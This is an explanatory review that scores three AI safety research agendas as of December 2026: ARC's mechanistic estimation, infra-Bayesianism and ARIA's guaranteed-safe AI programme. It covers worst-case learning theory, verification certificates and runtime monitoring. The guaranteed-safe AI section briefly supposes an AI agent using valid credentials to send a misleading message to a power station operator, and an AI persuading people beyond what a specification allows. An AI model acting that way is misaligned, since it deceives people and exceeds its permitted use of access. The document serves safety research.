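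Some facts come from the world and have no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did. ARC can accept this as a fact about the data, but if it accepted "the model behaves well when asked" in the same way, the explanation would be useless for safety. Matolcsi saw no clear line between the two cases. The answer in the 2026 comment is that the search should prefer simple facts. A pair of names takes very few weights to store, while a model's good behaviour in every situation is about as complicated as the model itself. This seems reasonable, but ARC has put off testing it until it can explain networks that don't depend on real data.

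ARC's answer to scrambled weights is to watch the network train. But developers often build new models on a base model they trained earlier, and if nobody recorded how the base model's structure formed, ARC's method may lack the information it needs. As Matolcsi understood it, this could make the plan unworkable unless the developer agreed to train a new model from scratch.

The most serious objection is still that, as Winer admits, there is no fully understood example of turning structure into an explanation. The other replies assume this step will work. ARC argues in its defence that its claims are now specific enough to fail quickly. Christiano, who returned as executive director in 2026, puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals at about 10% and thinks a failure could well become clear within 6 to 12 months.

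### Score in December 2026

The claim to score is that an algorithm can find explanations of trained networks using compute comparable to training, and that these explanations let a mechanistic estimator do at least as well as sampling. The hope is that developers will use the estimates to train away catastrophic failures too rare to appear in tests. No developer is known to have done this, so there is no safety benefit yet.

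| Trait | Score | What would raise it | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical contact | 1 | An estimator with an explanation beats sampling on several small trained networks | ARC limits its claims to network shapes where it already knows it wins |
| Modest scope | 1 | A useful guarantee for one family of trained networks, with a formal definition of "mechanistic" | The case for funding comes to depend on ending deception by AI systems altogether |
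| Closeness to real training | 2 | ARC builds an explanation during ordinary training on real data and uses it successfully | Methods for random networks turn out to be no help with trained ones |

Heuristic arguments score 1 for empirical contact. The experiments with small language models used trained networks, which is a reason to give a 2, but they came before the current claim, and the method that did best wasn't mechanistic. The challenge was a better test because ARC stated its expectation beforehand and outsiders could prove it wrong, but it used networks with random weights.

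The theorems about wide networks would get a 3 for modest scope by themselves. But a funder would be paying for the step to trained networks, and if that step fails, fast estimates for random networks will be of little use for safety. The score for closeness is higher because the estimators work from the actual weights of a particular network, and the plan is to follow gradient descent as it happens. It is below 3 because the proved results assume random weights and Gaussian noise instead of trained weights and real data.

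## Infra-Bayesianism

ARC's theory usually assumes that a network's inputs come from a known distribution. Infra-Bayesianism is meant to give guarantees for agents that don't know the distribution of their inputs.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

A Bayesian learner's predictions eventually match what it observes if it gives the true hypothesis any positive prior probability. Learning theorists call this condition realizability, and the guarantee does not hold without it.

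*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) describes an agent that watches a series of coin flips, assumes that the coin has a fixed bias, and starts out considering every bias equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, it gives the next head a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$. But the flips come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After seven flips the agent has seen five heads, so it gives heads a probability of 2/3, and the next eight flips are all tails. It then gives tails a probability of 0.65, and the next 16 are all heads. However long it watches, at the end of each run it considers the wrong face more likely on the next flip.

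Adding this sequence to the agent's hypotheses would solve this case, but no real agent can include every possibility. The world contains the agent itself and other agents that try to predict it, and a learner can't hold an exact model of something more complex than itself. A commenter on Gelb's essay objected that learning doesn't always require simulation, since a learner can sometimes tell two functions apart with one well-chosen question even if it could never compute either. Kosoy replied that such cases are contrived, and considers it very implausible that anyone could write down a learnable set of hypotheses that includes an exact description of the universe.

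### Sets of distributions

Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty that no single probability can reasonably describe. A rival's next move may be uncertain in this sense, but a fair coin toss isn't. Infra-Bayesianism represents Knightian uncertainty with a credal set, a closed set of probability distributions that also contains every weighted average of its members.

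Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe its own movements fairly well. The people around it are harder to predict, and may change their behaviour in response to the robot, so a hypothesis about them should only say which distributions are possible. The expected value of a reward $f$ under such a set $\Psi$ is the lowest that any member gives:

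$$E_\Psi[f] = \min_{\mu\in\Psi} E_\mu[f]$$

The agent chooses the action for which this worst case is best.

The agent assumes the worst only about what its hypotheses leave open, so the fact that almost any action could end in disaster need not paralyse it. It has an ordinary prior over many hypotheses, each of which is a credal set. One hypothesis might allow a driver to do anything except exceed the car's maximum acceleration.

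Gelb shows the advantage with a bet. A powerful predictor, Omega, asks one of two unrelated yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. A Bayesian who thinks the choice of question has nothing to do with the answers expects to gain 5 cents, and accepts. But Omega can predict the Bayesian's answers, and if at least one would be wrong, it asks a question the Bayesian will get wrong. This happens 75% of the time, so the Bayesian loses 47.5 cents on average. An infra-Bayesian whose credal set includes every way Omega might choose the question sees that any bet loses money on average in the worst case, and declines.

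### One safe arm and one uncertain arm

Learning theorists often study bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms. Suppose one arm pays $1 with probability 0.5, and the other pays $1 with a probability somewhere between 0.3 and 0.9. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over that range expects 60 cents from the uncertain arm and so chooses that arm. An agent following the worst-case rule compares 0.5 with 0.3 and chooses the safe arm.

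The Bayesian is right if the probability was drawn uniformly from the range and stays fixed. If the arm is bad, this will show in the results and the Bayesian can switch. But if an opponent can change the probability before every pull, the worst-case rule is right. The opponent could let the uncertain arm pay well until the agent relied on it, so past results wouldn't help the agent predict the next one. Over 1,000 pulls, the safe arm pays about $500, while the uncertain arm could pay anything from $300 to $900.

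Appel and Kosoy measure performance by regret, the shortfall from what a hypothesis guarantees. For a hypothesis $M$ and $T$ rounds, it is

$$\max_{\theta}\left(T\,\max_a f^M(a) - E_\theta\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]\right)$$

Here $f^M(a)$ is the worst-case expected reward of action $a$, $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$, and $\theta$ ranges over all environments that obey $M$, including those that react to the agent. In the example, the best guarantee is 50 cents a pull. Always pulling the safe arm gives no regret, while always pulling the uncertain one can give a regret of 20 cents a pull.

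This is a lenient standard. The safe arm could earn 40 cents less per pull than the best arm in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy chose the weaker comparison because earlier work had shown that the shortfall against the best choice in hindsight can grow exponentially with episode length.

Low regret still requires learning when the agent has several hypotheses. Suppose that under one of them, the uncertain arm's probability of paying is always at least 0.7. If that hypothesis is true, the agent has low regret only if it earns about 70 cents a pull, so it has to discover this and switch arms.

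### Why updating needs care

Applying Bayes' rule separately to each distribution in a credal set, the obvious way to update it, can make an agent abandon a good plan. Suppose a machine is in state A or state B, and there is no basis for giving either a probability. Someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, the agent receives $1 if the state is A. On tails, the agent can either take 40 cents or make a bet that pays $1 if the state is B.

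Before the toss, the best plan is to take the bet if the coin lands tails, which is worth 50 cents on average in either state. Planning to take the 40 cents instead would be worth 70 cents on average in state A but only 20 in state B. If the coin lands tails and the agent ignores what would have happened on heads, the bet has a worst case of zero, so the agent takes the 40 cents. An agent that always does this is guaranteed only 20 cents on average.

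The infra-Bayesian solution is to remember what the other branch was worth. Each distribution $\mu$ carries a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$, and the value of a reward $f$ becomes

$$\lambda E_\mu[f] + b$$

After tails, $\lambda$ is 0.5 in both states. The offset is 0 in state B and 0.5 in state A, because in state A heads had a probability of 0.5 and would have paid $1.

| Choice after tails | Value in state A | Value in state B | Worst case |
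|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on B | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.5 × 1 + 0 = 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Take 40 cents | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.70 | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0 = 0.20 | 0.20 |

The agent now keeps to its plan. If the set contains only one distribution, the offset is the same for every choice, and the method gives the same decisions as Bayes' rule. A drawback with larger sets is that the agent's beliefs after an observation depend partly on its goals, because the offsets depend on the rewards it would have received if it had observed something else. A Bayesian posterior doesn't have this drawback, since it works equally well for any goal.

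### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the open box holds $1. The closed box holds $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Whatever the predictor expected, taking both boxes pays $1 more, but agents that take both usually find the closed box empty.

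Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that an environment responds only to what an agent does, whereas this predictor responds to the agent's policy. If the agent takes one box with probability $p$ and the predictor's accuracy is $\alpha$, the expected reward is

$$10\left[p(2\alpha-1) + (1-\alpha)\right] + (1-p)$$

If the predictor is 90% accurate, taking one box is worth $9 on average and taking both is worth $2. Taking one box is better above 55% accuracy, which is where Aryal and colleagues' agent switched. This was a check of the code more than a test of the theory, because the agent was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start. Any agent that evaluated whole policies with this formula would do the same.

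The framework's own contribution is a way to turn such problems into ordinary worst-case ones. When the predictor is perfect, the agent treats the prediction as part of its Knightian uncertainty and adds an enormous imaginary reward to cases where the prediction is wrong. The worst case is then always one where the prediction is right. That case is worth $10 to an agent that takes one box and $1 to an agent that takes both, so an agent following the worst-case rule takes one.

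*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, Gelb's introductory series, covers several variants, including one with two transparent boxes and one about blackmail. Its main theorem on these problems requires pseudocausality, which roughly means that the outcome can't depend on what the agent would do in situations that have no chance of arising. A perfect predictor can violate this condition when both boxes are transparent, but a small chance of error restores it.

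### Results from 2020 to 2026

Appel (who writes online as Diffractor) and Kosoy presented the theory in August 2020, in a series that opens with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Few people could follow it. In 2022 Appel and Kosoy advertised a job for someone to help explain the theory, and they now recommend Gelb's series to newcomers instead of their own.

Some of the ideas are older. Statisticians have used sets of probabilities for decades, and agents in robust reinforcement learning also plan for the worst case. But researchers in that field typically train an agent in a simulation and assume that reality stays within a fixed distance of it, whereas Appel and Kosoy want the agent to learn from the real environment.

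Their April 2025 paper analyses how fast this can happen. It adapts the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how much reward an agent may have to give up when its actions don't reveal which hypothesis is true. If this coefficient shrinks fast enough as the agent's estimates improve, and good estimates are available, the average regret per round falls to zero. If it shrinks too slowly, no algorithm can guarantee regret below a fixed power of $T$ with an exponent less than 1.

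To make the estimates, Appel and Kosoy use an imaginary betting market, an idea they trace partly to a paper by Garrabrant and colleagues on logical induction. Each hypothesis is a bettor, and the algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. A true hypothesis would profit from persistently bad odds until it owned more than all the money, which is impossible, so the odds can't stay bad. With 1,000 hypotheses, the total error stays below about 12 with 99% probability, no matter how many rounds there are. (The error in each round is the squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.)

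For a standard kind of robust reinforcement learning problem, the paper's algorithm reduces the growth of regret over $T$ episodes from $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithms. After a million episodes, these terms are 10,000 and 1,000, although other factors also affect the regret. But the algorithm isn't computationally efficient, which is a serious limitation for a theory about agents with limited computing power.

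*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a simpler problem without probabilities. The learner predicts a set of possible outcomes, such as the positions a car could reach in the next second. It makes a mistake if the true outcome falls outside the set, or if the set includes an outcome that the true hypothesis rules out. Kosoy proves that, up to logarithmic factors, the number of unavoidable mistakes in $N$ predictions must either stay constant, grow like $\sqrt{N}$ or grow like $N$. The proof assumes that one of the learner's hypotheses is true, but this is easier to satisfy when hypotheses don't have to predict the driver's decisions.

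### The first working agent

Aryal and colleagues released the first working implementation in May 2026. They did the work in SPAR, a research mentorship program, and none of the 15 authors belongs to Kosoy's group. When they gave the agent a single distribution, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian one, as it should.

The next experiment used a bandit in which one arm paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always took the arm with the better worst case. It had lower worst-case regret than Bayesian agents that were certain of one particular pair of probabilities. But the paper acknowledges that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would have chosen the same arm, so the comparison was weak.

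The most informative experiment had one arm that paid 1 point 70% of the time and another that paid 30% of the time. In risky worlds, the better arm also had a small chance of costing 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent had Knightian uncertainty about whether its world was risky, while the Bayesian agents had a prior. The results for agents that always took the action they rated best were:

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
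|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well in risky worlds as a Bayesian with the right prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, it gave up nearly all the benefit of the better arm. A catastrophe in 1.5% of runs reduces the Bayesian's average score by roughly 15 points per run, less than the 40 points the infra-Bayesian agent lost by being cautious. That agent's worst-case rule is therefore worth using here only if the prior is unreliable.

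The experiment also doesn't test the problem infra-Bayesianism was designed for. Even the Bayesian agent with the badly wrong prior gave the true kind of world a probability of 1%, so the truth was among its hypotheses. A better test would use a world that neither agent could describe in full. The infra-Bayesian agent handles only problems in which its actions have no lasting effect on its situation, and its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

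### The learning-theoretic agenda

Infra-Bayesianism belongs to Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Kosoy's *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023* begins with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, and lists its shortcomings. AIXI needs unlimited computation. Its goals can refer only to its own observations, so they can't include reducing the number of people who have malaria. It also can't represent itself as part of the world. Infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning is one of the agenda's 18 research directions. Kosoy also regards quantilization as a special case of infra-Bayesianism.

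The agenda has a large gap concerning traps, which are actions that nobody can undo. Suppose going left leads to permanent success and going right to permanent failure in one possible world, and the reverse is true in another. No agent can be sure of low regret in both. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* acknowledges that neither theory has a good account of how to handle such cases. This matters for alignment because the worst AI catastrophes would be irreversible. Aryal and colleagues call their 1,000-point loss a trap, but their agents could carry on afterwards.

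Kosoy's proposed alignment protocol was first called PreDCA, then Physicalist Superimitation, and is now Computational Superimitation. The AI would:

1. Work out which computations the universe is running, using an extension of infra-Bayesianism.
2. Decide which of them are agents. A policy counts as strongly agentic if it pursues some simple goal so well that only a complex program could match it.
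3. Identify its user as the agent with which it has the closest loop of cause and effect when it starts running.
4. Infer the user's values from the period before the AI could influence them, and pursue those values more capably than the user can.

The restriction to the past is there so that the AI gains nothing by changing what the user wants. The protocol is still informal, and Kosoy thinks the case for a theory of agents is much stronger than the case for this use of it.

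Very few people work on this. Kosoy's group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), consisted of Kosoy and Appel when Kosoy applied for money to add a third researcher. The undated application, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, appeared on the funding site Manifund and raised nothing. CORAL had spent about $400,000 in the year before the application, funded by sources including MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, whose guaranteed-safe AI programme also uses Knightian uncertainty. Kosoy is also pursuing this research as a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel.

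### Patience and language models

In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution to alignment, but much less sure that the solution would arrive in time. Kosoy thought the work had progressed well for the hours invested and had met no fundamental obstacle, although most of it remained. In a later online discussion, Kosoy compared the goal to information theory, which engineers can use to design communication systems. Kosoy argued that without a similar theory of agents, nobody can be confident about which approach to alignment will work. Kosoy didn't expect any method to reduce the danger much within two years, but thought it more likely than not that there were over 15 years left, an estimate on which the case for patience depends heavily.

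Another participant found it hard to see how the theory applies to language models, which already learn from the text in their context without keeping an explicit list of hypotheses. The participant also doubted that theorems about worlds without traps were very relevant to making a language-model agent safe. If infra-Bayesianism is ever used in practice, it might be as a change to the loss function or optimizer during fine-tuning, to make a model more cautious in unfamiliar situations. Few of the theorems would then apply, and developers would mostly be using the general idea of being pessimistic under uncertainty.

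Kosoy replied that making language-model agents safer isn't a viable route to alignment, and declined to discuss practical versions of infra-Bayesianism in public because the information could be dangerous. Withholding them is reasonable if they would also make AI more capable, but it leaves outsiders with nothing to test on the systems that developers build.

Another objection is that useful hypotheses may have to be almost as detailed as Bayesian ones. A true statement that leaves most things open is easy to find, but an agent that relies on it will have only a weak guarantee. Appel and Kosoy expect partial descriptions to be much easier to specify and learn than complete ones. That may be true of cars and drivers, but nobody has shown it for anything as complicated as a language model's work.

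### Score in December 2026

Proponents of infra-Bayesianism claim that agents can learn partial descriptions of a world too complex to model and still have guaranteed performance, and that this can grow into a theory of agents strong enough to prove that an alignment protocol works. They hope developers will build AI systems with such a proof. No developer has used the theory this way, so it has produced no safety benefit yet.

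| Trait | Score | What would raise it | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical contact | 1 | An infra-Bayesian method beats Bayesian and robust ones with trained networks, in a world that none of their hypotheses fully describes | The advantage in risky worlds disappears in replications |
| Modest scope | 0 | The case for funding rests on one bounded guarantee, such as a regret limit for a particular kind of system | It can't go lower |
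| Closeness to real training | 1 | An efficient algorithm that trains a neural network and keeps a useful part of the guarantee | A proof that useful guarantees always need more computation than real learners have |

Infra-Bayesianism would have scored 0 on empirical contact before May 2026. The new experiments are small, but the ones in mostly safe worlds were a real test of the theory, and it did badly on them.

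The regret theorems alone would score 3 for modest scope. But CORAL has applied for funding to build a theory of agents and use it to prove alignment protocols sound, which amounts to a claim about alignment as a whole. Marcus Ogren, who is married to Kosoy, argues that individual ideas from the agenda could help other researchers even if the main plan fails, and he thinks this is far more likely than a provably aligned AI. If CORAL sought funding for one of those ideas, the score could rise.

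The program scores 1 for closeness because it describes an abstract learner. Kosoy suspects that deep learning may already approximate the kind of prior the program's researchers are looking for, but gives research on that question a low priority.

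## Guaranteed-safe AI

An infra-Bayesian agent has to learn its own partial description of the world. In guaranteed-safe AI, people write or audit the description beforehand, and deploy an AI system only if it has been proved safe enough according to that description. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the framework and compares AI with other dangerous engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a better theory of structures later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The paper calls for a similar standard for highly capable AI and argues that testing alone can't provide it.

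### World model, specification and verifier

A world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and what the AI will observe. As in infra-Bayesianism, a set with several members represents Knightian uncertainty.

A safety specification $\psi$ takes a policy $\pi$ (the AI's rule for choosing actions) and a world model $m$, and returns a number $\psi(\pi, m)$ between 0 and 1. This could be the highest probability of harm that the model allows. A verifier computes or bounds the number, and the system passes if the result is within an agreed range. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) gives the example of an AI controller that must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

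Each part can be weak or strong, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by level:

| Part | A weak version | A stronger version | The strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0–5) | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect (1) | Causal models that experts have fully audited (3) | No model, because the proof covers every possible world (5) |
| Specification (0–7) | Ordinary language that another AI interprets (2) | Hand-written rules for a few properties (3) | Everything people might want, in every context (7) |
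| Verifier (0–10) | Improvised tests (1) | Sampling with a known limit on what it has missed (8) | A proof short enough for people to read and check (10) |

They consider a verifier strong only from level 8 upwards.

The framework requires people to understand the world model and the specification, but not the AI system itself. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that this will often be easier, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. Even an untrusted AI can search for the proof, because a checker with a few hundred lines of code can verify it.

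### A certificate worked by hand

One kind of proof uses a certificate, a function that assigns a number to every state of the system. Suppose an AI controls the water level in a tank. The level starts two notches below the brim and three above the bottom. According to the world model, each minute it rises one notch with probability 1/11 or falls one with probability 10/11. The run ends when the tank overflows or empties. The specification allows at most a 1% chance of overflow.

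Let $V$ be 1 at the brim and ten times smaller with each notch down, so that it is 0.1 one notch below the brim and 0.01 at the start. From the start, the average value of $V$ a minute later is

$$\tfrac{1}{11}\times 0.1 + \tfrac{10}{11}\times 0.001 = 0.01$$

The average stays the same from every other level too. The proof then takes three steps:

1. Since $V$ never rises on average, its average value at the end of the run is at most 0.01.
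2. $V$ is never negative and equals 1 if the tank overflows, so this average is at least as large as the probability of overflow.
3. The probability of overflow is therefore at most 0.01.

The same argument works for any system with a function that is never negative, never rises on average (making it a supermartingale), starts at 0.01 and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most 1%, no matter how long the system runs, and proving this requires no simulation.

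The certificate also works with Knightian uncertainty. If the model specifies only that the chance of a rise is at most 1/11 and may change from minute to minute, $V$ still never rises on average.

But if the real chance of a rise is 1/5, the tank overflows about 6% of the time, and if it is 1/2, the tank overflows 60% of the time. The theorem is still true in both cases, but it describes a different tank. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this kind of error. Suppose a proof shows that a system will meet its specification for $n$ steps, and the world model has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step. The system will then meet the specification in reality with probability at least

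$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

For 1,000 steps and an $\epsilon$ of 1 in 1,000, this is only 37%. An $\epsilon$ of one in a million gives 99.9%.

For more complicated systems, researchers train a neural network to act as $V$ and then verify that it meets the conditions. Alessandro Abate and colleagues found in *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) that adding neurons can bring the bound closer to the true probability. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) certifies a neural network that balances a pendulum upright despite random disturbances, which it describes as a problem beyond the reach of traditional methods. A pendulum's state is two numbers, its angle and speed, but nobody has a comparable description of the people and computers that a general-purpose AI agent deals with.

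### ARIA's original plan

The main public test of the framework is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it around a "gatekeeper" workflow:

1. AI models help experts write a world model and a specification, and people audit every change.
2. Further training turns a capable AI model into a controller that is easier to verify.
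3. Another AI searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification.
4. A proof checker examines the proof, and people deploy the controller only if the proof is valid.

The programme aimed to refute three common claims, each with a demonstration:

| Claim | Planned demonstration | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | A tool with which experts who aren't mathematicians can write models and specifications | Continues, with broader aims |
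| AI that provably meets a specification can't compete | A controller with proven bounds that beats uncertified ones in simulation | Cancelled |
| Nobody would use such AI | An organization that runs it in production | Cybersecurity projects took its place |

Possible uses included balancing an electricity grid and planning clinical trials. Dalrymple also hoped that success would change how countries and companies compete. In a simplified game with illustrative figures, rivals believe that safe AI of this kind needs 30 years of research and would yield 3% of the profit from unrestricted AI. If a successful demonstration changed these beliefs to 13 years and 6%, agreeing to use superhuman AI only with such guarantees would become rational for them. The plan therefore depended on persuading people outside the programme as well as on proving theorems.

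The claim weakened even before the programme changed course. In a revision of the thesis, Dalrymple (2024) widened the machine-learning work to include estimates that become correct only as computing power grows without limit, as long as they also involve a deliberate search for failures. This combination is level 7 on the verifier scale, one below the level that Dalrymple and colleagues require for a strong guarantee.

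### The change of course

ARIA had planned to give one nonprofit £18 million for the machine-learning work, and first offered to pay up to five teams to write full proposals. It cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls expecting to choose none of the applicants. Each leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple predicted, and the abilities ARIA meant to pay for would probably soon appear in general-purpose models anyway.

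That is a good reason not to pay for those abilities. But the cancelled work also included the most direct test of whether a controller with proven bounds can outperform one without them. Better general-purpose models make this test easier to run but don't replace it.

ARIA then dropped the real-world demonstration, announcing on its *Safeguarded AI* page in 2026 that it would not go ahead with its second round of funding for cyber-physical projects, in which software controls physical equipment. These projects were meant to show a safer way of offering AI than a general chatbot. ARIA had assumed that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available, but concluded that rapid progress had proved this wrong. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director.

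In the second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely, so the programme will try to make society more resilient instead. The £18 million went to the toolkit, which is supposed to let many AI agents write mathematical models and proofs in parallel, store them in a database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof, and help people audit the assumptions. Its first application is cybersecurity.

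Ammann also lists open questions, including whether leading AI models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030. A proof checker works even if the AI that wrote the proof is untrustworthy, but the programme also needs AI agents that do useful work, so it depends to some extent on other people's alignment research.

### Results by December 2026

Most of the published results are theoretical. ARIA funds projects by Abate at Oxford and Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham, who continue to develop supermartingale certificates. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) cites a new paper they wrote with two co-authors on requirements for unending behaviour, such as always eventually returning to a safe state. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists many other theory projects, several in category theory, which the programme uses to combine different kinds of models. The page marks Kosoy's project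 on infra-Bayesian theory as closed.

The applied project that ARIA features most prominently concerns medicine supply chains. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and picked out promising uses. The team is now working with companies to build and test systems, but ARIA doesn't report a deployed controller with a proven bound.

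The cybersecurity work has a better design for producing evidence. ARIA's £20 million call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offers about £2.5–3.5 million to each of three to six "Blue Teams". In every eight-week cycle, a team spends six weeks building and verifying a piece of software. An independent Red Team then has a week to break it, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing a harder target. ARIA says the Red Team is necessary because the specification or the list of possible attacks may be incomplete, and assumptions about the rest of the system may fail in use.

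An earlier programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, is a precedent. Its formally verified software withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter with a crew. But the proofs required a lot of expert labour, which ARIA hopes AI will replace.

The first projects were due to start on 1 September 2026. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listing gave 31 October as the next deadline for further Blue Teams. In December, the *Safeguarded AI* page still said ARIA would announce the successful teams in the coming months, so there are no public Red Team results yet.

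Others have moved faster than ARIA. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude in October 2026 to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. This supports ARIA's view that AI can make large-scale verification practical, but it also makes it harder to know how much of any future progress to credit to ARIA.

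### Can anyone model the world well enough?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* anticipates this objection, and critics have continued to raise it since. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough for strong guarantees. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares requiring a sufficiently good model of human biology to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

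Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would itself need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible.

The last reply is the weakest. A dangerous AI needs a model good enough for one plan to work, but a guarantee needs a model that covers every way things could go wrong. Including uncertainty in the model helps, but wide uncertainty can make the bound useless. If the tank's model allowed the chance of a rise to be anything up to 1/2, no certificate could guarantee a chance of overflow below 60%. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay by one of the framework's co-authors,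 calls it "risible" to claim that useful bounds of this kind are feasible for the real world.

The same commenter thinks monitoring an AI system while it runs is an excellent idea, but asks why anyone would need it if they had a guarantee. They would need it because the guarantee depends on the world model, and monitoring can show that the model has stopped being accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend switching to a simple backup controller when this happens, and proving safety only for a limited period before checking again. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, also favours continuous monitoring and updating for AI security. It bases this on its own proof, which extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI.

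### What a specification leaves out

A system can satisfy its specification and still cause harm that the specification omits. As a starting definition, Dalrymple and colleagues say an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better one. They acknowledge that applying this definition in a realistic world model would be very hard, since someone has to choose the default and assign a value to every outcome.

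Persuasion is a particularly difficult case. The framework deals with human behaviour by allowing a set of possible reactions and requiring safety for all of them. If the set includes everything a user might do after reading a chatbot's answer, hardly any answer will pass. If the set is smaller, someone must show that a very persuasive AI can't push people outside it. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could write a specification against exploiting human psychology, and what share of valuable work would remain if such AI were limited to tasks with formally checkable results. Dalrymple's political plan needed the benefits to exceed 5% of what unrestricted AI could offer, but nobody has shown that they would.

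The best reply is to start with narrower goals. Engineers can specify that a self-driving car must not hit anything, even though they can't formally define what it means for its camera software to recognize a pedestrian correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest other limited requirements, such as a DNA synthesizer that can't make certain pathogens, or AI chips that work only in a permitted place. Such requirements could be very useful, but they don't cover most of what a general-purpose AI system might do.

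### Verified software and unverified AI

The 2026 programme avoids much of this difficulty because software is easier to specify than the world. But a proof about a firewall doesn't cover what an AI agent will do with its legitimate access. The agent could use valid credentials to send a misleading message to a power station operator while the firewall works exactly as specified. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports verified software but argues that it isn't a substitute for AI safety research and couldn't compete as a replacement for generally capable AI.

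The aim in Ammann's thesis is only to limit the damage that hostile people or AI systems can do, and the proofs cover only some of that danger. ARIA's call excludes deception of staff, badly configured systems, tampering with suppliers and attacks that exploit the physical hardware. ARIA estimates that attacks on software alone account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. Eliminating them would still be a major achievement, and defenders could concentrate on the rest.

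### Two scores in December 2026

The original proposal claims that developers can give highly capable AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee, relative to a world model good enough to trust. The hoped-for safety benefit is that developers will release such systems only with this guarantee. The 2026 programme claims that AI can make formally verified cyber defence practical on a large scale, which it is hoped will make society harder to attack.

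| Trait | 2024 proposal | What would lower it | 2026 programme | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical contact | 1 | Certified controllers fail in physical tests much more often than their bounds allow | 2 | Red Teams regularly break verified software in ways the proofs should have ruled out |
| Modest scope | 0 | It can't go lower | 2 | ARIA's case for funding comes to depend on containing superhuman AI |
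| Closeness to real training | 1 | Verification works only for controllers designed by hand | 1 | The tools prove useful only for code that people write |

The 2024 proposal gets a 1 for empirical contact because the pendulum experiments involve neural networks but are toy problems. It gets a 0 for modest scope because Dalrymple and colleagues present their approach as a way to solve the AI safety problem in general. They mention that partial successes would be useful, but they say the framework is needed to provide a guarantee for advanced AI. The proposal gets a 1 for closeness because the framework treats an AI system as a policy, however its developers trained it.

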